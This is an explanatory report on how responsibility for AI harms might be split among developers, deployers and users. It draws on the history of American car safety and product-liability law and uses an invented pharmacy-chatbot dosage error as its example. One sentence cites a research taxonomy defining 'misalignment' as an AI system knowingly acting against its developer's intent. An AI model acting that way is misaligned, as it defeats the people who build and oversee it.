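# Design responsibility and user blame for AI harms: lessons from the history of car safety

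## What does it mean to hold a designer or a user responsible?

Design responsibility is the idea that a product's maker should answer for harm that a better design would have prevented, even when the user made a mistake. User blame attributes the same harm to the user's mistake. Carmakers, safety researchers and courts argued over these two ideas for decades. The same argument now arises over who is responsible when an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a chatbot, contributes to an injury.

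In an invented case, Ana has a fever and asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website how often she can take a common painkiller. The chatbot replies that every two hours is fine. The packet gives the correct interval, at least four hours, and a line under the chat window asks customers to check all doses against the packet. Ana does not check, and after three days she is in hospital with liver damage. The pharmacy chain pays an AI company for the use of a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce replies, and offers the chatbot under its own name.

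Calling someone responsible for a harm can mean that they caused it, deserve blame for it, must pay for it, or are best placed to prevent the next one. One person might call Ana responsible, another the pharmacy, and another the AI company, and all of them could be right, because they may mean different things.

### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates causal, moral, legal and role responsibility, following a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish. The paper suggests that something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In Ana's case, the set includes the chatbot's wrong reply, the pharmacy chain's decision to offer the chatbot without any automatic check on doses, and Ana's failure to read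 the packet. Without any one of these, the remaining conditions would not have been sufficient for the liver damage. So the AI company, the pharmacy chain, Ana and the chatbot are all causes. This test doesn't require deciding which cause mattered most. It also means that "the user caused it" settles very little, since the same is usually true of several other parties.

Deserving blame takes more than causing harm. According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame only if they could have chosen not to cause the outcome, could reasonably have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. Ana could have read the packet, but it is debatable whether she had any reason to doubt a pharmacy's own website. Suppose the AI company had found in testing that the model got one in fifty dosage questions wrong, but didn't disclose this when it sold the model to pharmacies.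 Most people would then shift much of the blame to the company, even though the causes of the injury would be the same. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems such as the chatbot can be causes but cannot bear blame or legal liability, because they are not legal persons and cannot choose to act otherwise.

The duty to pay can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), an employee negligently crashes a company car while on company business. The employer may have to pay for the injuries, even if it took care in hiring the employee.

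The question of prevention is about who should do which tasks in future. Hart's nearest term is role responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that go with a position. Porter and colleagues say that the holder of a role should be able to fulfil it with the abilities and support they actually have. Their example of a bad assignment is expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. By that standard Ana is a weak safeguard. She was ill and had no training, and at best she could have protected one person on one occasion. The pharmacy chain could compare every dose in a reply with the limit on the packet, which would protect all its customers. The AI company could test and retrain the model on dosage questions, which would protect the customers of every business that uses it. None of this makes Ana blameless, and a person can consistently hold that she was careless, that the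 pharmacy should pay and that the AI company should fix the model.

In practice, people easily confuse these senses of responsibility. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because of its association with blame and liability. The confusion can also lead to one person being held responsible in every sense. In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but nobody else was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues call a person in this position a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the legal consequences because they were nearest to the machine and are often the easiest to pursue. Someone who absorbs the blame in the same way is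 a "moral crumple zone". The conviction may have been right as a verdict on the driver's conduct, but it did nothing to correct the engineering failures.

### Parties, failure and misuse

The developer, here the AI company, builds and trains an AI model or system. The deployer, here the pharmacy chain, puts the system into a product or service for others to use. Ana is the user. If she had passed the chatbot's advice on to her father and he had fallen ill, he would be a third party, someone harmed by a system he was not using, like a pedestrian hit by a car. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI company offers its own chatbot to the public.

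The EU's AI Act divides these roles a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The pharmacy chain might well count as one. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A doctor who consults a diagnostic tool at work is therefore a deployer under the Act, though in the ordinary sense the doctor is the user.

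With so many parties, it can be hard to find out who did what. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people and organisations contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Ana's lawyers would not know at the outset whether the two-hour interval came from the developer's training of the model or from something the pharmacy chain added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar reason for doubting whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI: harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially since full information about companies' risk management is not public.

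The parties also disagree about what kind of event took place. A failure is harmful system behaviour that no one intended, such as the chatbot's wrong reply. Misuse is use outside the maker's purpose or rules, and it can be careless or deliberate. Ana committed careless misuse when she did not check the packet as instructed. A person who lies to the chatbot to learn what dose would harm a relative commits deliberate misuse. A clearer warning or an automatic check may be enough to stop a careless user, but someone who means harm will ignore the warning and try to get round the check.

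In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind sort AI risks on a similar basis, by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They reserve "misuse" for cases where a user intentionally instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, so the term excludes careless misuse. They divide what this report calls failure into "mistakes", where the system causes harm without knowing that it will, and "misalignment", where it knowingly acts against the developer's intent, in a very broad sense of "knowing". The researchers warn that their categories overlap and do not cover everything.

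Ana's injury required both a failure and a careless misuse. In a dispute over such an event, each side tends to emphasize the cause that helps its case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the death of a driver whose Tesla, running on Autopilot, steered into a highway barrier. The plaintiffs argued that the semi-autonomous system had a design defect, while Tesla blamed the driver's misuse and inattention.

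### Basic legal concepts

Claims like these fall mostly under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. In the United States it is largely state law, and judges made most of it case by case. California's tort law is a convenient guide because the state publishes model jury instructions, though other states differ on some points.

Negligence is carelessness that breaches a duty to someone else and injures them. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it, and injured them as a result. A defendant is normally liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a driver who causes a fatal collision while looking at a phone.

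Under strict liability, someone injured by a defective product can recover damages from the seller without proving that the seller was careless. The rule exists partly because a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. The standard example is the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. It has a manufacturing defect, which is fairly easy to identify because the other 9,999 bottles show what the maker meant to produce.

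A design defect is harder to show because every unit has it, leaving no good unit for comparison. The Supreme Court of California addressed this problem in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*. Ray Barker, a construction worker with little training on a high-lift loader, was filling in for its regular operator. While he was lifting lumber on sloping ground, co-workers thought they saw the load tipping and shouted to him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. Barker argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a seat belt and a roll bar. The manufacturer replied that he lacked skill and had misused the loader on unsuitable terrain. Justice Tobriner (1978) set out two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff (the person suing) needs to satisfy only one.

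Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A kettle whose handle becomes too hot to hold would fail. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what new drawbacks it would have had. A product can fail this test even if its dangers are obvious. Tobriner cites a power mower with an unguarded hole. Any buyer could see the hole and expect the danger, yet the court had held that the mower could still be defective.

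*The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of American states have abandoned or restricted the consumer-expectation test in favour of risk-utility. In the version of risk-utility that the American Law Institute proposed in 1998, the question is whether a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks (quoted in CALI's law-school text *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*).

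Tobriner endorsed a scholar's remark that the law on makers had moved "from fault to defect". A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose if its product is unsafe, so a finding of design defect decides who pays without necessarily assigning blame. Fault and defect still overlap, because jurors who weigh the cost of a safer design against the danger are doing much the same thing as jurors who judge whether the designer was careful. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the model instruction on consumer expectations, quote a later appeal ruling that there is no practical difference between claims of defect and claims of fault in design cases.

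Even a well-designed product is defective if it lacks adequate warnings or instructions, a defect known as failure to warn. One example is a telescope with poor instructions for fitting its sun filter. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires the plaintiff to show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, and that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it. Sellers have no duty to warn of obvious dangers, such as the risk of being cut by a knife.

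Foreseeable misuse is misuse that a reasonable maker would expect and can be required to design for. People stand on kitchen chairs to reach high shelves, so a chair maker should consider standing as well as sitting. California's jury instructions refer to a product "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way. Misuse is a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. In Barker's case, the trial judge directed the jurors to the loader's "intended use", and they found for the manufacturer by ten votes to two. The higher court reversed the judgment, partly because the jurors should have considered the loader's reasonably foreseeable use. It did not decide whether the loader was defective. The EU's AI Act has a similar concept, which covers use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour.

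Comparative fault lets a court divide the loss. Suppose a driver looking at a phone hits a cyclist who is riding at night without lights, the damages are $100,000, and the jury assigns 30 percent of the responsibility to the cyclist. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the cyclist receives $70,000. The Council's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* allows the same reduction in strict liability cases, so a maker can pay for a defect while the user bears part of the loss for careless use. According to Justia's fifty-state survey, *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws*, about a dozen states reduce damages this way whatever the plaintiff's share of fault. More than thirty bar recovery once that share reaches 50 or 51 percent, and a few still follow the older rule, under which any fault bars the claim. A cyclist 60 percent at fault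 would receive $40,000 in the first group of states and nothing in the others.

*Law Proofing the Future* maintains that these concepts already supply the basic tools for AI: makers answer for defects, users answer for negligent use, and courts and juries decide what was reasonable. The doubts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* seem to concern proof more than concepts. A design defect in Ana's chatbot is easy enough to describe, but evidence of one is much harder for Ana to find. *Barker* partly addresses this problem. The court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, reasoning that the manufacturer knows most about the feasibility and cost of other designs. Ana would still have to show that the design was a cause.

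### Why compare AI with cars?

Car safety is a useful comparison because its long, well-recorded history shows that the four questions can have different answers. Drivers went on causing most crashes, and courts went on holding careless drivers liable, yet responsibility for preventing injury moved towards the companies that made the cars. One case that Tobriner discusses shows how this could happen. A passenger was injured when the car she was riding in exploded during an accident, and she sued General Motors for putting the fuel tank in a vulnerable position at the left rear bumper. Drivers had no control over where the tank went. Her claim depended on whether General Motors could have put it somewhere else without creating a greater danger in more common kinds of crash, not on whether the company had caused the accident.

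## Why were drivers blamed for road deaths, and what changed that?

In the early 1920s, newspapers usually blamed the motorist when a car killed someone in an American city. Pedestrians, pushcart sellers and children at play had as good a claim to the street as vehicles did. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes a common view, shared by many motorists, that anyone who drove faster than a horse-drawn vehicle was solely responsible for the consequences. Most judges upheld people's right to cross where they liked. A safety expert complained in 1923 that the average juror would make the car owner pay regardless of who had caused the accident.

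By that year cars were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people annually, Norton said in an interview for 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, and about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. That was roughly 16 deaths for every 100,000 Americans. Federal estimates give about 24 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, compared with fewer than six in 1964.

The typical victim was therefore a third party, and blaming the user meant blaming the driver for hurting someone else. But the proposal that most alarmed the car industry was to change the car. In 1923, some 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring speed governors, which would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and voters rejected the ordinance by about seven to one. According to Norton, the scare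 convinced the industry that it had to change public opinion about who belonged in the street.

### How pedestrians became "jaywalkers"

"Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone too simple to know how to walk in a city. Drivers were using the word against pedestrians by 1909, in reply to being called "joy riders". Car clubs and local safety councils then spread it through public safety campaigns. Factory posters gave them a model. These featured "Otto Nobetter", a fictional worker who maimed himself every week through carelessness. New compensation laws had made employers pay for industrial accidents, and the posters shifted some of the responsibility back to workers.

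In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts gave pedestrians cards that said they were jaywalking and that cutting corners, permissible when traffic was horse-drawn, was now dangerous. At a safety parade in New York, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. A Los Angeles traffic code that took effect in 1925 confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. Its author worked for a commission that car interests dominated. At first the police whistled at offenders instead of fining them, because the local automobile club had found that public ridicule worked better than anything else. Other cities copied the code.

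The industry also tried to influence what newspapers printed about accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, set up an accident news service in 1924. Reporters filled in the chamber's forms, and the chamber decided who was to blame and sent the newspapers statistics to print. Before the first form came back, George Graham, who ran the service, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. He suspected that this was "a smoke screen" to hide the industry's shortcomings.

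Norton searched five major newspapers and found 124 articles using the word in 1924 alone, compared with 119 in all the years through 1922. The timing fits Cobb's suspicion but doesn't show how much of the change came from the news service. Norton concedes that nobody can prove a link between car advertising and editorial policy, even at the friendliest papers, whose readers may have sympathised with drivers. The evidence of intent is much stronger, because Graham and others explained the plan in speeches and trade journals. Some of the advice was sensible, since pedestrians did take foolish risks in fast traffic. The Los Angeles automobile club also promoted tunnels that let children walk to school without crossing the road.

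### The three Es and "the nut behind the wheel"

Careless drivers were also criticised. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which summarises Norton's later work, lists the supposed culprits from the 1920s to the 1960s as reckless drivers, jaywalkers and badly designed roads. Most safety work in that period followed the "three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement. Engineering meant wider lanes, gentler curves and, later, motorways. Education meant school driving courses and many slogans, and enforcement meant licences, speed limits and fines.

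Cars were largely missing from this list. The National Safety Council, a private body that led much of the campaigning, later pointed out that a government conference in 1924 had produced 26 recommendations on designing safer vehicles. But no federal agency could make manufacturers follow them. Americans of the 1920s put their effort into preventing crashes. Their response differed from that of later generations, but in *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton cautions against concluding from this that they tolerated road deaths.

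Much of that effort was half-hearted or had little evidence behind it. President Truman complained in 1946 that a person in Missouri could buy a driving licence at the corner drugstore for 25 cents (Weingroff, *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*). In 1959 the federal Bureau of Public Roads reported to Congress that studies of driver training were too badly designed to show whether it worked. Standard licence tests had little relation to safety, and more searching tests predicted accidents so poorly that using them to exclude even a few dangerous drivers would also have excluded many safe ones.

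Officials and campaigners jokingly called the driver "the nut behind the wheel", which implied that the driver was the car's only faulty part. In 1954 President Eisenhower asked the nation to go a day without an accident. On that first Safe Driving Day 51 people died, compared with 60 on the equivalent Wednesday a year earlier, a difference small enough to be chance. On the second, in 1955, 89 people died, against 81 on the comparable day of 1954, and there was no third. Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* quotes the *Baltimore Sun*'s verdict that the day "was a flop".

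The long-term figures gave defenders of the three Es a better argument. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962, according to numbers quoted in the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024). Critics preferred to divide by population, which gave 26.1 deaths per 100,000 people in 1940 and 24.9 in 1964. Both calculations are sound, because each mile had become safer but Americans drove so many more miles that their chance of dying in a crash in any given year had barely changed. Neither rate shows that slogans and fines caused the improvement, as roads and medical care were improving too. The mileage rate then rose to 5.7 in 1964, when about 47,700 people died.

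### Why do people get hurt?

Hugh DeHaven survived a plane crash while training as a pilot during the First World War, and came to believe that the buckle of his safety belt had caused his internal injuries. If he was right, a different buckle would have spared him those injuries in the same crash.

DeHaven tested the general idea by studying people who had survived long falls. He used newspaper reports to find cases where he could establish how far a person had fallen, what they had hit and how deeply it had given way. His 1942 paper described eight falls from heights of roughly 50 to 150 feet. In one, retold by Scroll.in, a 27-year-old woman fell from a seventh-floor window, broke through a pine-board roof and landed on her head at about 40 miles per hour. She had a cut scalp, grazes and a fractured bone in her neck, and DeHaven noticed that the roof was more badly damaged than she was.

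If a person falls a height *h* and then stops over a distance *d*, the average deceleration in multiples of gravity (g) is about *h* divided by *d*. Someone who falls 50 feet onto concrete and stops within half an inch undergoes about 1,200 g. If soft earth or a thin roof gives way by six inches, the figure drops to 100 g. The same force also does less damage across the whole back than on a small area of the skull. DeHaven concluded that a body could briefly withstand about 200 g if the force acted across its length, and that designers of planes and cars could prevent injuries by spreading the force over more of the body and more time.

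Eight survivors cannot show how often people survive such falls, and DeHaven had to estimate the forces from dents and heights. But a few good counterexamples were enough to refute the prevailing view that high-speed impacts were unsurvivable. A later review, *Injuries are not accidents*, traces modern injury control to this work.

Cornell University's medical college set up a crash-injury project in 1942 with DeHaven as director. The project began with aircraft and expanded to cars in the early 1950s. Police officers and doctors sent in reports and photographs of real crashes, and the researchers matched each injury to its cause. They repeatedly found that doors burst open and people were thrown out, steering columns struck drivers in the chest, and passengers hit hard metal dashboards. The remedies were stronger door latches, energy-absorbing steering wheels, padding and seat belts. Because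 the project mostly collected crashes in which someone had been hurt, it was better at showing how injuries happened than at measuring how dangerous a particular car was to drive.

John Stapp, an Air Force physician, could measure the forces that DeHaven had only inferred. He strapped volunteers, most famously himself, into a rocket-powered rail sled that stopped abruptly. On his last ride, in December 1954, the sled reached 632 miles per hour and halted in about 1.4 seconds, subjecting him to a peak of more than 40 g. Blood vessels burst in his eyes and he briefly lost his sight, but he recovered. The experiments showed that the human body was much less fragile than a typical car crash suggested, provided that something held it in place. However, a fit officer in an elaborate harness did not represent an unbelted family in a car well.

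This research separated the causes of a crash from the causes of injury. When a car hits a tree, the car stops first and the driver keeps moving into the steering wheel. Safety researchers called this the second collision. The driver's mistake might explain why the car hit the tree, but the manufacturer had chosen the steering wheel. "Crashworthiness" became the term for how well a car limits injury in a crash. To show that a crashworthy car was feasible, Cornell's aeronautical laboratory and the insurer Liberty Mutual built two prototypes, in 1957 and 1961, as part of a ten-year project costing $250,000. The second had 24 major design features, including a rollover bar and a safer steering assembly.

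### Moynihan and Haddon treat crashes as a disease

Specialists already knew these findings well when Daniel Patrick Moynihan brought them to a wider public with "Epidemic on the Highways", an article in the political magazine *The Reporter* in April 1959. Moynihan, later a US senator, had chaired a traffic safety committee for the governor of New York. He borrowed his framework from epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations. Epidemiologists look at the host who falls ill, the agent that transmits the illness and the environment where the two meet. For road injuries, these were the driver, the car and the highway.

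A doctor can stop an epidemic by acting on whichever factor is easiest to change. Moynihan wrote that telling people to drive carefully was like fighting typhoid by urging every family to boil its own water. America had eighty million drivers, with every kind of temperament, but perhaps a dozen people controlled the design of its cars. His argument was about prevention and did not depend on drivers being blameless.

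Weingroff sets out the evidence that Moynihan used, some of which was weak. C. Hunter Shelden, a physician, had estimated that removing the hazards inside cars would prevent 75 percent of deaths, or 28,500 a year. A Cornell estimate was that seat belts alone would prevent 5,500. Nobody had yet tested either figure on the road. Moynihan also noted that two-thirds of road deaths occurred at speeds below 50 miles per hour. This suggests that many fatal crashes happened at speeds at which padding and belts might help, though it doesn't show that speeding is harmless, since most driving takes place below 50.

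William Haddon, a physician, brought scientific rigor to the study of road deaths. He directed New York's Driver Research Center from 1957 to 1961 and worked with Moynihan on state policy. In 1964 he and Edward Suchman published *Accident Research*, a large collection of studies intended to put the field on the same footing as other public health research. Haddon complained that accidents were the last major cause of death and injury that educated people explained in "extra-rational terms", much as their ancestors had explained plagues. He had studied the part that alcohol played in fatal crashes, and he wanted the same standard of evidence for every measure, whether it concerned the driver, the car or the road. His division of an injury into what happens before, during and after the event later became the basis of the Haddon matrix.

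### Nader, the Corvair and General Motors

Ralph Nader made car design a national political issue. He was a young lawyer whom Moynihan, by then at the US Department of Labor, had hired as a part-time consultant in 1964. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. Nader drew on the knowledge of engineers and doctors rather than doing his own crash research, and asked why manufacturers had not used that knowledge. According to figures from the book repeated in *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore* (O'Shea, 2020), the industry spent 23 cents per car on safety research and $700 per car on the annual model change, most of it styling.

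Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that "a civilized society should want to protect even the nut behind the wheel". He argued that people would keep looking out of the window and driving drunk, and that the car should be a "second line of defense" for them and for anyone they hit.

The book's first and most famous chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a small rear-engined car that General Motors (GM) launched for the 1960 model year. In a hard turn, the rear suspension could let a wheel tuck under the car. Nader argued that this made the 1960 to 1963 models prone to spin out of control and roll over with ordinary drivers at the wheel. GM modified the suspension for 1964 and replaced it for 1965.

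In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published tests comparing the early Corvair with other small cars of its time. The agency concluded that the Corvair was not abnormally likely to lose control or roll over, and that it handled at least as well as some of its competitors. Nader rejected the finding, but it seriously weakens his best-known example. It has less bearing on the rest of his case, because the argument for padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns depended on what happened to people in a crash, whatever caused it.

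GM did more than anyone to make the book famous. Shortly before it was published, the company arranged for private detectives to investigate Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about his sex life and politics, and asked whether his Lebanese parentage had made him anti-Semitic. GM first called this a routine inquiry into whether Nader was working for people suing over the Corvair. On March 22, 1966, its president, James Roche, apologised before the Senate subcommittee and a national television audience. The detectives had found nothing to discredit Nader. He sued, and GM settled for $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021). The scandal wasn't evidence about the safety of GM's cars, but it made the book a bestseller and the industry much harder to trust.

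### The industry's case

Carmakers had serious arguments against regulation. John Gordon, Roche's predecessor at GM, made the main one at a safety congress in 1961. He said it was defeatist and unrealistic to give up on teaching drivers to avoid accidents and try instead to make collisions harmless. Accident reports seemed to support him, since they overwhelmingly recorded drivers' errors.

John Connor, the US Secretary of Commerce, answered that these reports tended to describe accidents in terms of traffic violations, so driver error was bound to appear as the cause. An analysis by the Bureau of Public Roads had also shown that the drivers who had accidents were almost entirely different each year. Taking every driver with two or more accidents off the road would have made virtually no difference to the following year's total. Most accidents were rare lapses by people who normally drove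 responsibly, which made them hard to prevent by finding and correcting bad drivers. It was also possible to teach drivers and pad dashboards at the same time.

The National Safety Council correctly pointed out that Nader had said too little about whether people would wear seat belts, without which many other improvements would be less effective. One of Nader's own principles was that the best safety measures do not depend on people's repeated cooperation. An ordinary seat belt has to be fastened on every trip, so it doesn't meet that standard the way a collapsible steering column does.

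The industry's second argument was that customers did not want safety. Ford had advertised safety features on its 1956 models, and Chevrolet had outsold it. Even Moynihan accepted the industry's conclusion that safety didn't sell. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Nader disputed this. He pointed out that Chevrolet had outsold Ford in other years too, that the 1956 Ford had barely changed from the year before, and that Ford's own figures showed the safety options had attracted buyers. One model year could not settle the question either way. Consumer choice was also a weak argument when it came to the safety of third parties such as pedestrians, who had no say in the design of the cars that hit them.

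Manufacturers also objected to the cost, and other opponents warned that federal standards would damage the economy and leave car designers little reason to innovate. Manufacturers had refused public health officials' request for seat belt mountings in every car mainly because of the expense, even though each mounting cost only about 50 cents. Nader's comparison with the $700 spent on model changes showed that the industry could afford more safety, but not that buyers would have preferred it to new styling. He replied that a few manufacturers should not decide by themselves how much protection everyone got.

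Finally, the industry and its allies argued that safety was a matter for the states. This was plausible for licences and speed limits, but much less plausible for cars sold nationwide. President Johnson warned that the alternative to federal rules was "50 different standards for 50 different states", which would not have suited the manufacturers either. By the summer of 1966, manufacturers were asking Congress for mandatory standards, though they still wanted a commission of state officials to have a major role in setting them.

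### The 1966 acts and the first standards

In 1964, Congress had required cars bought by the government to meet safety standards. The resulting list of 17 items included padded dashboards, stronger door latches and steering columns designed for impact. Nader thought officials had let manufacturers weaken the list, since it mostly covered equipment they already sold as options. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act covered every new car. The Senate passed its version by 76 votes to none, and the House approved the final text by 365 to none. Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966, together with the Highway Safety Act.

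Congress made manufacturers responsible for road safety while still holding drivers responsible. The vehicle act directed the government to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a car's design, construction or performance, and from injury when accidents happened anyway. Manufacturers had to notify owners of safety defects. They faced fines of up to $1,000 per violation and up to $400,000 for a related series of violations. The highway act required states to run approved programmes covering driver education, licensing, road design, accident records and emergency services, or lose some federal highway money.

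Johnson put Haddon in charge of the agencies that administered both acts. Haddon's staff issued about twenty vehicle standards at the end of January 1967, and most applied to cars built from January 1968. The standards required seat belts, padded interiors, stronger door latches and hinges, safer windscreens, and brakes with a back-up circuit. They generally specified a result and left the method to the manufacturer. In a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier, for example, the steering column could move no more than five inches towards the driver.

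Haddon left in February 1969 to run the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Nader had attacked for never mentioning vehicle design. Road deaths kept rising, to a record 54,589 in 1972, although the rate per 100 million vehicle miles fell to 4.3. The standards applied to newly built cars, and Americans took years to replace their old ones.

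## How did carmakers become liable for injuries in crashes that drivers caused?

From 1967, federal officials could require safer designs in new cars, but the vehicle act did not compensate people injured by unsafe designs. They had to sue the manufacturer under tort law. Until 1968, courts usually rejected such claims if the design had not caused the crash.

### Buyers gain the right to sue the maker

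In the early twentieth century, a carmaker could argue that it owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer, usually a dealer. The New York Court of Appeals rejected that defence in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson was in his Buick when it suddenly collapsed and threw him out. One wheel was made of defective wood, and its spokes had crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect, and that nobody had done one.

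In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals held that a maker must take care if it knows that a danger is probable and that people other than the buyer will share it. Buick claimed to owe a duty only to the dealer, but Cardozo observed that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. Buick could not shift the responsibility to its supplier either. The court expected Buick, as the maker of the finished car, to put the parts through ordinary, simple tests before selling it.

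MacPherson's wheel had caused his accident, so his victory did not help people who crashed for some other reason and were hurt worse because of the car's design.

### Is a collision part of a car's intended use?

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side of the station wagon collapsed onto him and killed him. The station wagon had an X-shaped frame with no steel rails along its sides, and his widow, Barbara Evans, argued that side rails would have protected him better. She did not claim that the frame had caused the collision.

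The plaintiff in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966) lost without a trial. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case under Indiana law by two votes to one. Judge Knoch accepted that GM could foresee collisions, but wrote that a car's "intended purpose" did not include taking part in them. He reasoned that GM also knew people sometimes drove into water, yet nobody suggested that it had to fit cars with pontoons. He thought legislators should decide whether to require cars that were safe to collide in.

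Judge Kiley dissented, arguing that GM had to give reasonable protection in accidents that were foreseeable but that a careful buyer could not avoid. Kiley also quoted an advertisement for GM's 1959 Oldsmobile, which promised that solid steel side rails would "provide added protection against impacts on the body sides". GM had evidently thought about collisions when selling that car.

Two years later, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen had been driving a borrowed 1963 Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. The car's solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches in front of the front tyres and ran unbroken to directly in front of the driver. Larsen alleged that it acted as a spear in a crash like his. His complaint was separate from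 Nader's about the suspension, so the government's later handling tests have no bearing on it.

GM argued that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy during a collision. Judge Gibson agreed that a manufacturer only had to design a car for its intended use, but he reasoned that this use was travel on real roads, where collisions were "statistically inevitable". He cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some point involved in an accident that injured or killed someone. A manufacturer that knew these figures could hardly claim that accidents were outside a car's intended use. One of Gibson's sources for the estimates was an article that William Haddon had co-written.

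The duty Gibson described was limited. GM had to take reasonable care to protect people in a collision, which meant weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. It did not have to build a crash-proof car, "or even one that floats on water". Because GM had won in the lower court without a trial, the judges assumed Larsen's allegations were true and sent the case back. They did not decide whether the steering assembly was defective.

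*Larsen* prevailed partly because the judges in *Evans* had made an odd distinction. In an earlier case, a passenger had lost the sight of one eye when the driver braked suddenly and threw him against an ashtray with a jagged edge. The court allowed the claim against Ford, even though the ashtray had nothing to do with the braking. The judges in *Evans* said that case was different because the ashtray was unfit for its intended use. But ashtrays are not intended to hit passengers, just as car doors are not intended to be hit by other cars. If Ford had to consider sudden braking, it is hard to see why GM could ignore collisions, which were just as foreseeable and more dangerous.

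The argument for leaving the matter to legislators had also weakened. Congress had now passed the 1966 vehicle act, which said that a manufacturer who met the federal standards could still be liable under judge-made law. Legal scholars mostly criticised *Evans* as too restrictive. In 1976, Florida's highest court adopted the Eighth Circuit's reasoning in *Larsen*, and many other courts did the same. *Evans* had applied Indiana law, but even the Indiana Supreme Court traced the modern rule to *Larsen* in *Green v. Ford Motor Co* (2011).

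### What does the injured person have to prove?

The crashworthiness doctrine makes a carmaker liable for injuries from the second collision, in which the occupant hits the car's interior, even if the carmaker had no part in causing the crash. The carmaker is liable only for the enhanced injury, meaning the harm beyond what the same crash would probably have done to someone in a reasonably safe car.

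The injured person therefore has to prove what would have happened in a different car, usually by identifying a safer design and showing how much less severe the injuries would have been. Some crashes are so violent that no feasible design would have helped. Law Journal Newsletters describes the burden of proof as "dramatically higher" than in an ordinary product case, which gives manufacturers a distinct advantage.

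GM argued in *Larsen* that the extra injury was too difficult to assess. Gibson replied that juries already made similar divisions when they applied comparative fault, and that difficulty was no reason to leave an injured person with nothing. Courts still disagree about what to do when the evidence is not enough to divide the injury. Some reject the claim, while others make the manufacturer pay for the whole injury unless it can prove which part the crash would have caused anyway.

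The California Supreme Court case *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978) was a dispute over a door latch. In 1970, Kirk Daly was driving an Opel on a Los Angeles freeway when it hit a metal divider fence at between 50 and 70 miles per hour. The car spun, the driver's door opened, and Daly was thrown out and killed. Both sides agreed that his injuries would probably have been fairly minor if he had stayed inside.

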